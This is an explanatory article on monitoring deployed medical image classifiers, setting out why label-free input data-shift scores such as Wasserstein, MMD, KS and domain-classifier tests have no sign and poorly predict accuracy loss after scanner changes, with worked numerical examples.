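# Why input data-shift scores fail to predict performance loss in deployed medical AI

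## What does it mean to monitor a medical AI system after deployment?

Monitoring a medical AI system after deployment means checking that it still performs as well as it did when the hospital approved it, now that clinicians are using it on patients. Most of the systems discussed here are medical image classifiers, which take in an X-ray, a mammogram or a picture of a tissue slide and return a probability of disease. Before release, developers test a classifier on images whose correct diagnoses they know. After release, it receives images from new patients and new machines without the correct diagnoses.

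A pathology laboratory might use a classifier to flag digital images of tissue that appear to contain tumour. To produce the images, technicians cut the tissue into thin slices, stain them so that the cells stand out, and scan the slides. The classifier is frozen, meaning that its internal parameters stay as the developers left them. Then the laboratory replaces its scanner with another manufacturer's model. The patients and their tissue are the same as before, but the new images differ a little in colour, contrast and sharpness. The laboratory now needs to know whether the classifier still performs as well as it did.

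Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) point out in *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* that a properly installed algorithm with fixed software versions should not drift on its own. When its results go wrong, the cause usually lies upstream, in the staining, scanning or data handling. Geneva University Hospitals, which process more than 230,000 slides a year, have their own tool for detecting the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Every quarter, staff check it by re-reading four representative slides per scanner model. This would expose a gross failure but cannot measure accuracy, because a tool that is right on 85% of slides will get all four right about half the time. The hospital also runs automatic checks on slide quality and on the spread of the tool's outputs.

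### Why a hospital cannot simply watch the accuracy

Computing accuracy requires a correct answer, called a label, for each image. A label might be a pathologist's reading, a biopsy result or the patient's later history. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) write in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that data collected after deployment arrive without labels, which makes performance hard or impossible to assess.

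The labels needed to check a model's predictions often become available eventually, but the delay varies widely. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Outcomes typically arrived after 24 to 72 hours for a model of deterioration on hospital wards, 3 to 14 days for a sepsis model, 7 to 30 days for a risk model built on CT and MR images, and two to eight weeks for a diagnostic tool in specialty clinics. Outcomes in cancer screening take far longer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, used 39 months of follow-up. If a clinic changed its equipment today and waited that long for outcomes, it would learn of a fault more than three years after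 it began.

Labeling also takes experts' time. To check a radiology tool, radiologists usually have to annotate images by hand, which *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes as laborious. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring their AI, largely because many of their projects were still in early validation. A fairly common method was to compare the AI's past results with the radiology reports. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

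Some labels are never created. If an AI system reports "normal" chest X-rays with no radiologist involved, there is no second reading to compare with the AI's, and the usual discrepancy audits stop. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of those images anyway, which brings back some of the work.

The labels that do turn up can also be misleading. Dermatologists biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so, as Castro and colleagues note, lesions with a biopsy result are not representative of lesions in general. Using a model can also distort its labels, as Kopanitsa points out. If an alert prompts a doctor to treat early and the patient never deteriorates, the alert will look like a false alarm in the record.

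The hospital has the image and the model's output immediately for every patient. Methods that use only these are called label-free. A common one compares a batch of new images with a reference set, the data on which the model is known to work, and computes an input shift score, a number for how different the two are. The next section explains how to compute one.

### What can change: the images, the disease, the definitions

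Suppose X is an image and Y is its correct answer, such as "tumour" or "normal". P(X), the distribution of inputs, describes how often each kind of image appears. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", describes how likely each answer is for a particular image. Their product, P(X,Y), describes how often images and answers occur together. A classifier is an estimate of P(Y|X) that its developers fitted to training examples. An input shift score uses only images, so it can register only changes in P(X).

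*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of data shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relationship between inputs and diagnoses, P(Y|X), does not. The paper's example is a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, whom doctors diagnose by the same rules. In a label shift, often called a prevalence shift in medical imaging, the disease becomes more or less common, as in an outbreak, but looks the same when it occurs. In a concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, as when a new clinical guideline attaches a different diagnosis to the same findings.

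A pure concept shift does not change the images or their proportions, so an input shift score stays flat even though the model keeps giving answers that are wrong under the new guideline. A prevalence shift does change the mix of images, because diseased tissue looks different from healthy tissue. It is easy to mistake for a change of equipment because, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a change in image characteristics and a change in disease frequency may alter a model's outputs in similar ways.

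The laboratory with the new scanner is an example of acquisition shift, the kind of shift that matters most for what follows. Castro and colleagues define the term for medical imaging by adding a third quantity, Z, for the patient's actual anatomy, and treating the image, X, as an imperfect measurement of it. An acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Z), which means that the same anatomy produces a different image because the scanner, resolution, contrast or protocol has changed. One of their examples is a brain-tumour model developed on high-resolution research scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine and then used with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines.

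The review *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences between scanners, a form of acquisition shift, under covariate shift, which assumes that P(Y|X) is unchanged. That assumption can fail, so acquisition shift does not always belong in this category. Suppose that a certain shade of purple nearly always meant tumour on the old scanner, and that the new scanner renders some healthy tissue in the same shade. The same pixels would then indicate a different probability of tumour. Dolin and colleagues warn that one usually cannot verify the assumption without testing for it explicitly, and such a test needs labels. Even if the assumption holds, the classifier may still make more errors on the new scanner, because it was fitted to the old scanner's images and may estimate P(Y|X) badly for images unlike them.

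### How a classifier gets from an image to an answer

A neural network first converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images that the network represents as similar have embeddings that are close together. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tests a tumour classifier on slides from several hospitals. Each of the classifier's embeddings has 512 numbers, and a final step turns the embedding into a probability of tumour.

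Somebody then has to make a medical choice about the decision threshold, the probability at which the answer switches from "normal" to "tumour". *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model for ovarian tumours with a commonly recommended threshold of 10%. At that threshold, doctors accept that up to nine women with benign tumours will have more extensive surgery than they need for each woman with a malignant tumour who gets the right operation. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs at which the answer switches. An image can change a great deal without crossing the boundary, or cross it after a slight change.

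Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. The Geneva tool was tested on 5,316 small image patches, of which 549 contained the bacterium. It had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 94%, which means roughly 40 missed patches and 290 false alarms. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case reduces misses but increases false alarms.

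The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not use a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the model ranks cases. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would not change the AUC, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for surgery.

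The division would ruin calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each patient in a large group a 0.8 probability of having the disease, about 80% of them have it. A model can rank patients well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse.

### When is a shift harmful?

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the definition that later work builds on. Choose a loss, for instance one point for every wrong answer, and call its average the model's risk. Choose a tolerance ε before looking at the new data. The shift is harmful if

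risk on the new data > risk on the reference data + ε

and benign otherwise, which includes the case where the model improves. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) keeps the same inequality and applies it to a running average over time.

On this definition, whether a shift is harmful depends first of all on the model. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, researchers scanned slides from 112 cases of sarcoma and similar-looking conditions on three makes of scanner, and trained classifiers on top of several large pathology models. When the training slides came from one make of scanner and the test slides from another, the same change of scanner noticeably reduced accuracy with some of the models, while accuracy stayed high with two others, TITAN and UNI-v2.

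Whether a drop in performance counts as harmful also depends on how large a loss the hospital will tolerate. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports on a model that outlines tumours, tested on one set of slides scanned with five scanners. Its average overlap with the reference outlines ranged from 82.9% to 84.6%, which the study describes as no substantial difference. Moving from the best scanner to the worst would therefore lose 1.7 percentage points, which is harmful if the hospital tolerates a loss of only one point but acceptable if it tolerates two. Dolin and colleagues would set the tolerance by asking what drop is clinically meaningful, which no formula can determine.

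The choice of performance measure also matters, because a shift can be harmless on one measure and harmful on another. An expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator points out that a loss of sensitivity means missed diagnoses, while a loss of specificity means needless tests and anxiety (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*).

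The type of shift does not determine whether a model's performance falls, either. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulate a label shift (a change in class prevalence) in which one class falls from 70% to 30% of cases. The two classes are so distinct that a model that separated them before the shift still does so afterwards. They conclude that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful, not on whether it is a covariate or label shift.

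Guan and Zhou borrow two words from medicine for the signals a monitor can give. A diagnostic signal shows that something has changed, while a prognostic signal indicates whether performance is falling or will fall. Both words describe the monitor's signals here, not a patient's diagnosis or outlook. The borrowing is a little loose, since a doctor's diagnosis names the disease, whereas a diagnostic signal may show only that the new images look different.

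Dolin and colleagues make much the same distinction in statistical terms, using two separate tests. The first checks whether the old and new data come from the same distribution, and the second checks whether performance has dropped by more than the tolerance. Even clear evidence that the distributions differ does not settle whether performance has dropped that much, and finding out ordinarily requires labels. Running only the first test risks false alarms. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) finds that existing label-free shift detectors are prone to them when a shift does not harm performance, and each one can lead experts to check a model that works.

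The laboratory with the new scanner can compute a data-shift score within days because it needs only a batch of new images and a reference set. The score may well be very large. Would that mean the model is failing?

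## What do input shift scores measure, and why do they have no sign?

A very large score would show only that the new scanner's images differ a lot from the old ones, because the usual formulas don't include diagnoses or the classifier's errors.

### From a batch of images to an alarm

The laboratory uses a neural network, often the classifier itself, to compute an embedding for each new image and each image in the reference set. If each embedding has 512 numbers, every image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the two sets of images form two clouds of points. A formula then reduces the difference between the clouds to a single score. Some monitors sound an alarm when the score passes a fixed threshold. Others convert it into a p-value, the probability of a score at least that large if both clouds came from the same distribution, and sound an alarm when the p-value falls below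 a level such as 0.05.

The reference set can be data other than the model's training data. Hospitals usually cannot get the training data of a commercial product, so Guan and Zhou use a portion of deployment data on which the model performs as expected.

Shift tests usually work better on embeddings than on raw pixels. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, simulated many kinds of shift in small everyday images and compared ways of detecting them. With 50 new images, tests on raw pixels detected about 26% of the shifts, while the same tests on a classifier's output probabilities detected 47%. But compressing images loses information, so the score misses any change that the network discards. Rabanser and colleagues note that such cases are trivial to construct but expect them to be very rare in practice.

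### The formulas

Call the reference distribution P and the new one Q.

The **Wasserstein distance** treats P as a pile of earth and asks how far, on average, one must move the earth to turn it into Q by the cheapest route. For a single feature the cheapest route pairs the lowest old value with the lowest new value, the next lowest with the next lowest, and so on. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, write this as

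W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t)| dt

where F⁻¹(t) is the value below which a share t of the old data lies, and G⁻¹(t) is the same for the new data. With many features the distance is hard to estimate from samples, because the error shrinks only like n^(−1/d) for n images and d dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many images.

The **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a point x lies from the reference average μ, in units of the reference set's own spread. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which applies it to networks that outline organs and lesions, gives the formula

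D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. With one feature, D is the number of standard deviations between x and the average. A variant in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) takes the distance to the nearest class average, such as that of tumour images or that of normal ones. To score a whole batch, one can put the batch's average in place of x. Dividing by the spread means that a feature that hardly varied in the reference set can produce an enormous distance after a small change. If its standard deviation was 0.01, a change of 0.1 counts as ten.

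The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test** handles one feature at a time. Let F(x) be the share of old values at or below x, and G(x) the share of new ones. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

KS = maximum over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

An embedding with 512 features needs 512 such tests, and some will come out significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.0001.

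**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** starts from a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two points. The common Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Let X and X′ be random old images, and Y and Y′ random new ones. In the form that *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) uses,

MMD² = E k(X,X′) + E k(Y,Y′) − 2 E k(X,Y)

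where E means the average. This is the average similarity among old images, plus that among new images, minus twice the similarity between old and new. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel.

The **classifier two-sample test** trains a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell old images from new ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out five steps: labelling the old images 0 and the new ones 1, shuffling them and setting some aside, training on the rest, measuring accuracy on the images set aside, and computing a p-value. If nothing has changed, accuracy should stay near 50%. Some tools instead report the domain classifier's AUC, which measures how well it separates new images from old ones. This is unrelated to the tumour classifier's AUC, which measures how well that model separates diseased cases from healthy ones.

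The **proxy A-distance** rescales the domain classifier's test error ε. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) gives it as 2(1 − 2ε), so it ranges from 0, when the classifier is guessing, to 2, when it makes no mistakes. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) defines the underlying A-distance as twice the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event in a chosen collection. *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) notes that the proxy A-distance, like many distances, has no built-in threshold between "similar" and "dissimilar".

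*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) applies three of these approaches to tissue and retinal images: a domain classifier, MMD with a kernel learned by a neural network, and KS tests on a classifier's output probabilities. All three are label-free. The study concerns changes in the mix of patients or equipment, where every new image looks like something in the reference set. Checking images one at a time for outliers cannot detect such a change, so the whole batch has to be compared with the reference set.

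### A worked example with one feature

Suppose an embedding has just one feature, stain darkness. In the reference set, it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). The new scanner adds δ to every value, so the new data follow N(δ,1).

Every quantile moves by δ, so the Wasserstein distance is |δ|. The average also moves by δ and the standard deviation is 1, so the Mahalanobis distance is |δ| too. For the domain classifier, *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) proves that the best possible AUC between two normal distributions with the same spread is Φ(|δ|/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. The lowest possible error is Φ(−|δ|/2), which determines the proxy A-distance. The largest gap between the two cumulative curves is halfway between the averages and equals 2Φ(|δ|/2) − 1.

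For MMD, take the Gaussian kernel of width 1, k(a,b) = exp(−(a−b)²/2). Two random old values differ by an amount distributed as N(0,2), and averaging the kernel over that distribution gives 1/√3, or 0.577. Two new values give the same. Between an old and a new value the average similarity is 0.577·exp(−δ²/6). Putting the three together,

MMD² = 1.155 (1 − exp(−δ²/6))

| Score | δ = 1 | δ = 3 | δ = 5 | Ceiling |
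|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 3 | 5 | none |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 3 | 5 | none |
| KS statistic | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Ideal domain classifier's AUC | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.9998 | 1 |
| Ideal proxy A-distance | 0.77 | 1.73 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Squared MMD, kernel width 1 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.155 |

The Wasserstein and Mahalanobis distances keep growing with the shift, while squared MMD, the domain classifier's AUC and the two scores closely related to that classifier level off. Increasing δ from 3 to 5 raises the Wasserstein distance by two thirds but the AUC by only 0.02. Once a domain classifier can tell nearly every new image from an old one, a further change can hardly raise its score, even though that change may be more damaging.

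Where MMD levels off depends on the kernel's width. With a width of 5 instead of 1, the squared MMDs in the example become 0.04, 0.30 and 0.71. According to *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026), a common choice of width is the median distance between all pairs of points in the samples. This width changes with each new batch, so comparing raw MMD values across batches is risky.

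Guan and Zhou adjust for the differing scales by dividing each score by a baseline, which they get by scoring batches drawn from the reference set against the full set. This helps, but the resulting multiple still depends on the batch size. In the example, the average of 50 unchanged values is typically about 0.11 from zero, and the average of 5,000 about 0.011. The same shift of δ = 1 would therefore be roughly 9 times the baseline with batches of 50 and 89 times with batches of 5,000. A domain classifier's AUC has a baseline of about 0.5 and a maximum of 1, so its multiple cannot exceed about 2.

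### Why the scores have no sign

If the new scanner makes the stain look lighter instead of darker, δ is −1 instead of 1. Every score in the table stays the same, because the formulas take absolute values or squares, or use the largest difference in either direction.

For a single feature, the laboratory could find the direction of the shift by subtracting the old average from the new one. This would show that the images had become lighter, but not whether the classifier had become worse. With 512 features, the cloud can move in infinitely many directions. Which of them cause errors depends on where the classifier's decision boundary lies, which none of the formulas take into account.

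The scores also don't take the classification task into account. Suppose a laboratory runs two tumour classifiers on the same slides and computes its shift score from a third network's embeddings. Both classifiers get the same score, even if only one stays accurate on slides from the new scanner. Computing the score from a classifier's own embeddings makes it depend on that model's first stage, but still leaves out the final step from embedding to probability. The KS tests that Koch and colleagues run on output probabilities include that step, but they are still unsigned because the statistic measures how much the distribution of probabilities has changed, not whether the probabilities have become less accurate.

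Combining all the features into one number also loses information about which features moved and by how much. If 25 uncorrelated features each move by one standard deviation, the Mahalanobis distance is √25 = 5. The distance is also 5 if only one feature moves, by five standard deviations. The classifier might rely heavily on that feature or ignore it. A change in a single important feature can also be hard to detect among hundreds of unchanged ones. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) examines this weakness in MMD and other tests, which become less likely to detect a real difference as the number of dimensions grows.

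### What a small p-value means

P-values put different tests on a common scale, but they depend on the number of images as well as the size of the change. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that if nothing has changed, a domain classifier's accuracy on n test images is approximately normal, with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). Suppose the accuracy is 55%, which for an ideal classifier in the one-feature example corresponds to a shift of only δ = 0.25. With 100 test images, chance alone produces an accuracy at least that high about 16% of the time, which is too often to trigger an alarm. For the same shift, the p-value is about 0.0008 with 1,000 images and below 10⁻²² with 10,000.

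They also derive the test's power, the probability that it detects a real change. If the domain classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε and the significance level is α, the power is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1−α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

If a classifier can tell the two sets of images apart with a true accuracy of 55%, a test at the 0.05 level has a 26% chance of detecting the shift with 100 test images and a 94% chance with 1,000. The KS test also depends on sample size. Ramdas and colleagues explain that one multiplies the gap between the two cumulative distributions by √(mn/(m+n)), where m and n are the sizes of the two sets, before looking up the p-value. A busy hospital can therefore get a tiny p-value from a trivial change, and a small clinic can miss a large one.

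When a score has no simple theoretical distribution, a permutation test can give the p-value. Koch and colleagues use one for their domain classifier and for MMD. The test pools the old and new images, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split scores at least as high as the original split between old and new.

### False alarms when nothing has changed

A monitor that runs every day has many chances to raise a false alarm. If nothing changes, a test at the 5% level repeated on 30 independent days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. *What Changed?* (2026) calls such repeated testing invalid under continuous monitoring. It also tries a betting e-process, which measures evidence of change as the winnings from bets against "no change" and stays valid however often the monitor checks the data. In the paper's benchmark, this method raised no false alarms but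 took 20% longer to detect real changes.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with five common detectors. Each day's batch came from the reference data, so every alarm was false. Singh varied the batch size from 50 to 500 and repeated each run with five random seeds. The data were the Adult Income records, a standard table with 14 features per person, so the results may not carry over to medical images.

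The population stability index (PSI), which is widely used in industry, was the worst detector. It sorts each feature into ten bins and compares how full they are. With its usual threshold of 0.2, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with batches of 100, on 12.2 with 150, on 1.6 with 200 and on none with 300 or more. A batch of 50 puts about five records in each bin, so two more or fewer changes a bin's share by 40%. A domain classifier with an alarm threshold of AUC 0.6 raised false alarms on 3 days with batches of 50 and on 0.4 with 200.

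The KS test, MMD and a related density comparison (LSDD) averaged at most 0.6 false alarm days. These low figures are harder to trust because one test a day at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 KS tests a day should give many more. According to Singh's abstract, the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. The supposedly uncorrected runs may already have used a stricter threshold.

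Singh also added a gradual shift of up to 20 years to the age feature alone. The KS test, which examines each feature separately, detected the largest shift on 90% of the days in the drift period, and the domain classifier detected it on 46%. MMD, which combines all 14 features, never detected it, which Singh attributes to the default kernel settings. In all these figures, a detected change counts as a success. The simulation did not measure whether the change in age would have made any model less accurate.

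### Detecting a shift and judging its "malignancy"

Rabanser and colleagues wrote in 2018 that data shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. They treated the "malignancy" of a shift, meaning whether it damages predictions, as a separate question to answer after detecting the shift.

Two of their examples show why. In one, a classifier learned to recognise 100 objects from photographs taken at angles between 0° and 175°, and then received photographs taken from the other side. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. The other example used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images are supposed to come from the same distribution. The tests still found a difference between them. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A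 KS test comparing the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the difference was harmless.

To judge whether a shift was harmful, they used the domain classifier to pick out the images it most confidently identified as new. An expert would label only those images, and low model accuracy on them would suggest a harmful shift. They acknowledge that having someone available to label images is a strong assumption. The selected images are also the least like the old ones, so the model may do worse on them than on the whole new batch. In their experiments, however, the method approximated the true accuracy well with a hundred to a thousand times fewer labels than images.

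## When does a change in the images change the model's accuracy?

If the correct diagnoses stay the same, a change in the images affects a model's accuracy only when it moves some of them across the decision boundary. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change relative to the boundary.

### Shifts along the boundary and across it

Many classifiers get from an embedding to a probability by a linear final step. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results:

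s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the embedding's numbers, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is a constant. A larger s means a higher predicted probability of disease. With a decision threshold of 50%, the model's answer switches at s = 0. These points form a straight line if the embedding has two numbers, and a flat 511-dimensional surface if it has 512.

Suppose a new scanner adds the same vector, δ, to every embedding. This vector has one part parallel to the boundary and one part perpendicular to it. Only the perpendicular part can change an answer, because the parallel part leaves every image's s and probability unchanged. The Wasserstein distance equals the length of δ, regardless of its direction.

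With 512 numbers, there are 511 independent directions along the boundary and only one across it. If δ pointed in a random direction, its component across the boundary would typically be about 1/23 of its length. Scanner changes are not random, so this fraction can't be used to estimate how often they do harm, but it makes large harmless shifts unsurprising.

The same shift can harm two classifiers unequally because their decision boundaries differ. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes two models trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary to detect heart disease from nine features such as age and blood pressure. On patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.70 for a model built from decision trees and from 0.85 to 0.42 for a small neural network. An AUC below 0.5 means the network tended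 to rank healthy patients above sick ones.

### Four shifts in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and half the images show disease. The diseased images scatter around (+1, 0) and the healthy ones around (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The classifier labels an image diseased when x₁ is above 0, so its boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0.

The accuracy is then Φ(1) = 0.841, the probability that each image falls on the correct side. On average, x₁ is 2 higher in a random diseased image than in a random healthy one. This difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.921.

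| Change | Wasserstein distance | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.841 | 0.921 |
| (a) Every image moves 5 units along x₂ | 5 | 0.841 | 0.921 |
| (b) Every image moves 1 unit to the right along x₁ | 1 | 0.739 | 0.921 |
| (c) The class centres move in to ±0.5 | 0.27 | 0.691 | 0.760 |
| (d) The class centres move out to ±1.5 | 0.39 | 0.933 | 0.983 |

In (a), the images move parallel to the boundary, so none crosses it. An ideal domain classifier could distinguish the new images from the old ones almost perfectly, yet the tumour classifier loses no accuracy.

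In (b), the healthy images are scattered around the boundary, so the classifier wrongly flags half of them. The diseased images move further into the correct side, and sensitivity rises to 97.7%. Accuracy is the average of 97.7% and 50%, or 73.9%. The AUC stays the same because every x₁ rises by the same amount, which preserves the images' ranking. Moving the boundary to x₁ = 1 would restore the old accuracy.

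In (c), the two classes overlap more. The line x₁ = 0 is still the best boundary, but it classifies only 69.1% of the images correctly. The average of all the images stays at (0, 0), so the Mahalanobis distance between the old and new averages would be zero, even though this shift is the most harmful in the table.

The average also stays the same in (d), although accuracy improves. A score that accounts for the spread of the images detects both changes. The standard deviation of x₁ across all images starts at 1.41, falls to 1.12 in (c), where the classes move together, and rises to 1.80 in (d), where they move apart. The change is 0.30 in (c) and 0.39 in (d), so the helpful shift scores higher than the harmful one. The Wasserstein distance also scores the helpful shift higher.

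Two changes in the images can produce the same overall average and spread of x₁ but very different accuracy, so a monitor cannot distinguish them from those two measures alone without labels. Suppose the class centres stay at ±1 and the standard deviation within each class halves, perhaps because the new scanner produces more consistent images. The overall average of x₁ is again zero and its overall standard deviation is 1.12, the same as in (c), but accuracy is 0.977 instead of 0.691.

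This example uses convenient numbers, and other numbers would put the scores in a different order. It proves that a larger shift score can go with a smaller loss of accuracy, but finding out how often that happens in practice requires experiments.

### Which physical changes resemble which case?

A new scanner can differ from the old one in its optics, focus, compression and colour processing. A uniform colour offset, such as one that makes every image slightly more purple, is likely to move all the embeddings in roughly the same direction. This may have little effect on accuracy if the classifier makes little use of that colour, but it may change accuracy substantially if the classifier relies on it.

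Blur and low resolution remove fine detail, such as the texture of cell nuclei. If that detail helped separate tumour from normal tissue, the classes move closer together as in (c), as happened with a pathology model described in the next section. Low contrast or a weak stain can have the same effect. Sharper optics, higher contrast or a stronger stain may push the classes apart as in (d).

These pairings are only rules of thumb, because a network can respond unexpectedly to a change in pixels. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a classifier to find metastases in lymph-node images from three hospitals in the Camelyon17 collection, then tested it on images with visibly higher contrast from another hospital. Accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.81, although the rule of thumb would suggest an improvement.

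### How close is a scanner change to a constant offset?

Both (a) and (b) assume that a scanner adds the same δ to every embedding. Some evidence for this assumption comes from pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on many slides to produce embeddings for other people's classifiers. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) took 225 small image tiles of colorectal cancer that seven scanners had captured from the same stained tissue. They computed embeddings with the foundation model H-Optimus-0 and plotted them in two dimensions. Each scanner's embeddings formed a cloud of points, and the seven clouds seemed largely to be shifted copies of one another, which the study calls a "near-linear offset".

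If the offset were exact, a new scanner could produce only (a), (b) or a mixture of them. The AUC of a linear classifier would never change, and any loss of accuracy would depend on a single number, the component of δ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. But the plot shows only one tissue type, one stain and one model, reduced to two dimensions. Filiot and colleagues conclude from further tests that correcting the finished embeddings can reduce the scanner's effect but not remove it.

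In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) measured how far a tissue region's embedding moved from one reference scanner to the others, using 480 regions that five scanners had each captured. For one foundation model, the average distance was 18.65, and subtracting each scanner's average shift reduced it to 11.33. For a second model, the same correction reduced it from 17.55 to 13.81. The distance would have fallen to zero if each scanner shifted every region's embedding identically, so the constant part is substantial but far from the whole shift.

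The offset also varies between scanners. When Hou and Huang treated a scanner as new and subtracted the average offset of the others, the distances fell only to 15.94 and 15.84. A laboratory could not safely reuse the offset another laboratory measured for a different scanner.

The distance that remains after correction differs from region to region, so the remaining shift could move the classes together or apart, or run along the boundary between them and leave accuracy unchanged. Hou and Huang acknowledge that a shorter distance does not establish that a classifier's predictions will stay the same. In a simulation, their correction for scanner shifts raised agreement (where 1 is perfect) by 0.121 for a final grading step that was sensitive to the scanner, but by only 0.009 for one that was already robust.

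Measuring an offset is much easier with two scans of the same tissue. *SCORPION* (2025), which introduced the 480 regions, found that images from the five scanners overlapped substantially when the researchers pooled them all, but separated easily when they matched each region with its own rescans. Differences between tissues had hidden the differences between scanners. A hospital that compares last month's patients with this month's has only unmatched scans.

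### Why some models are insensitive to a new scanner

Training can make a potentially harmful shift harmless. Suppose x₂ records which scanner made the image. If the training set contains diseased and healthy images from many scanners in equal proportion, x₂ does not help to predict disease. The classifier then learns a weight near zero for x₂, so the boundary runs parallel to the scanner's offset, as in (a).

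If most of the tumour slides came from one scanner, x₂ would help classify the training data and the classifier would learn to use it. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of slides from more than 140 institutions, carries this risk. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that each of its site codes goes with a single cancer type, so a model that recognises the site can infer the cancer type without using any features of the disease.

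Even a slight dependence on the scanner can make a classifier less accurate after a shift. Tilting the boundary in the two-dimensional example by 10 degrees reduces accuracy on the original images only from 0.841 to 0.838, which a validation study would probably miss. After the 5-unit shift in (a), the tilted classifier's accuracy falls to 0.757, while the upright classifier's stays at 0.841.

Developers who lack images from many scanners can imitate that variety with stain augmentation. They randomly alter the stain colours of the training images but keep the labels the same, which trains the network not to base its answer on those colours. Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, compared 28 training methods and found that stain augmentation can be very effective, although no method was best in every situation. *Contrastive fine-tuning*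 notes that altering colours does not explicitly address differences in optics, resolution or compression, and may suppress colour information that matters for the diagnosis.

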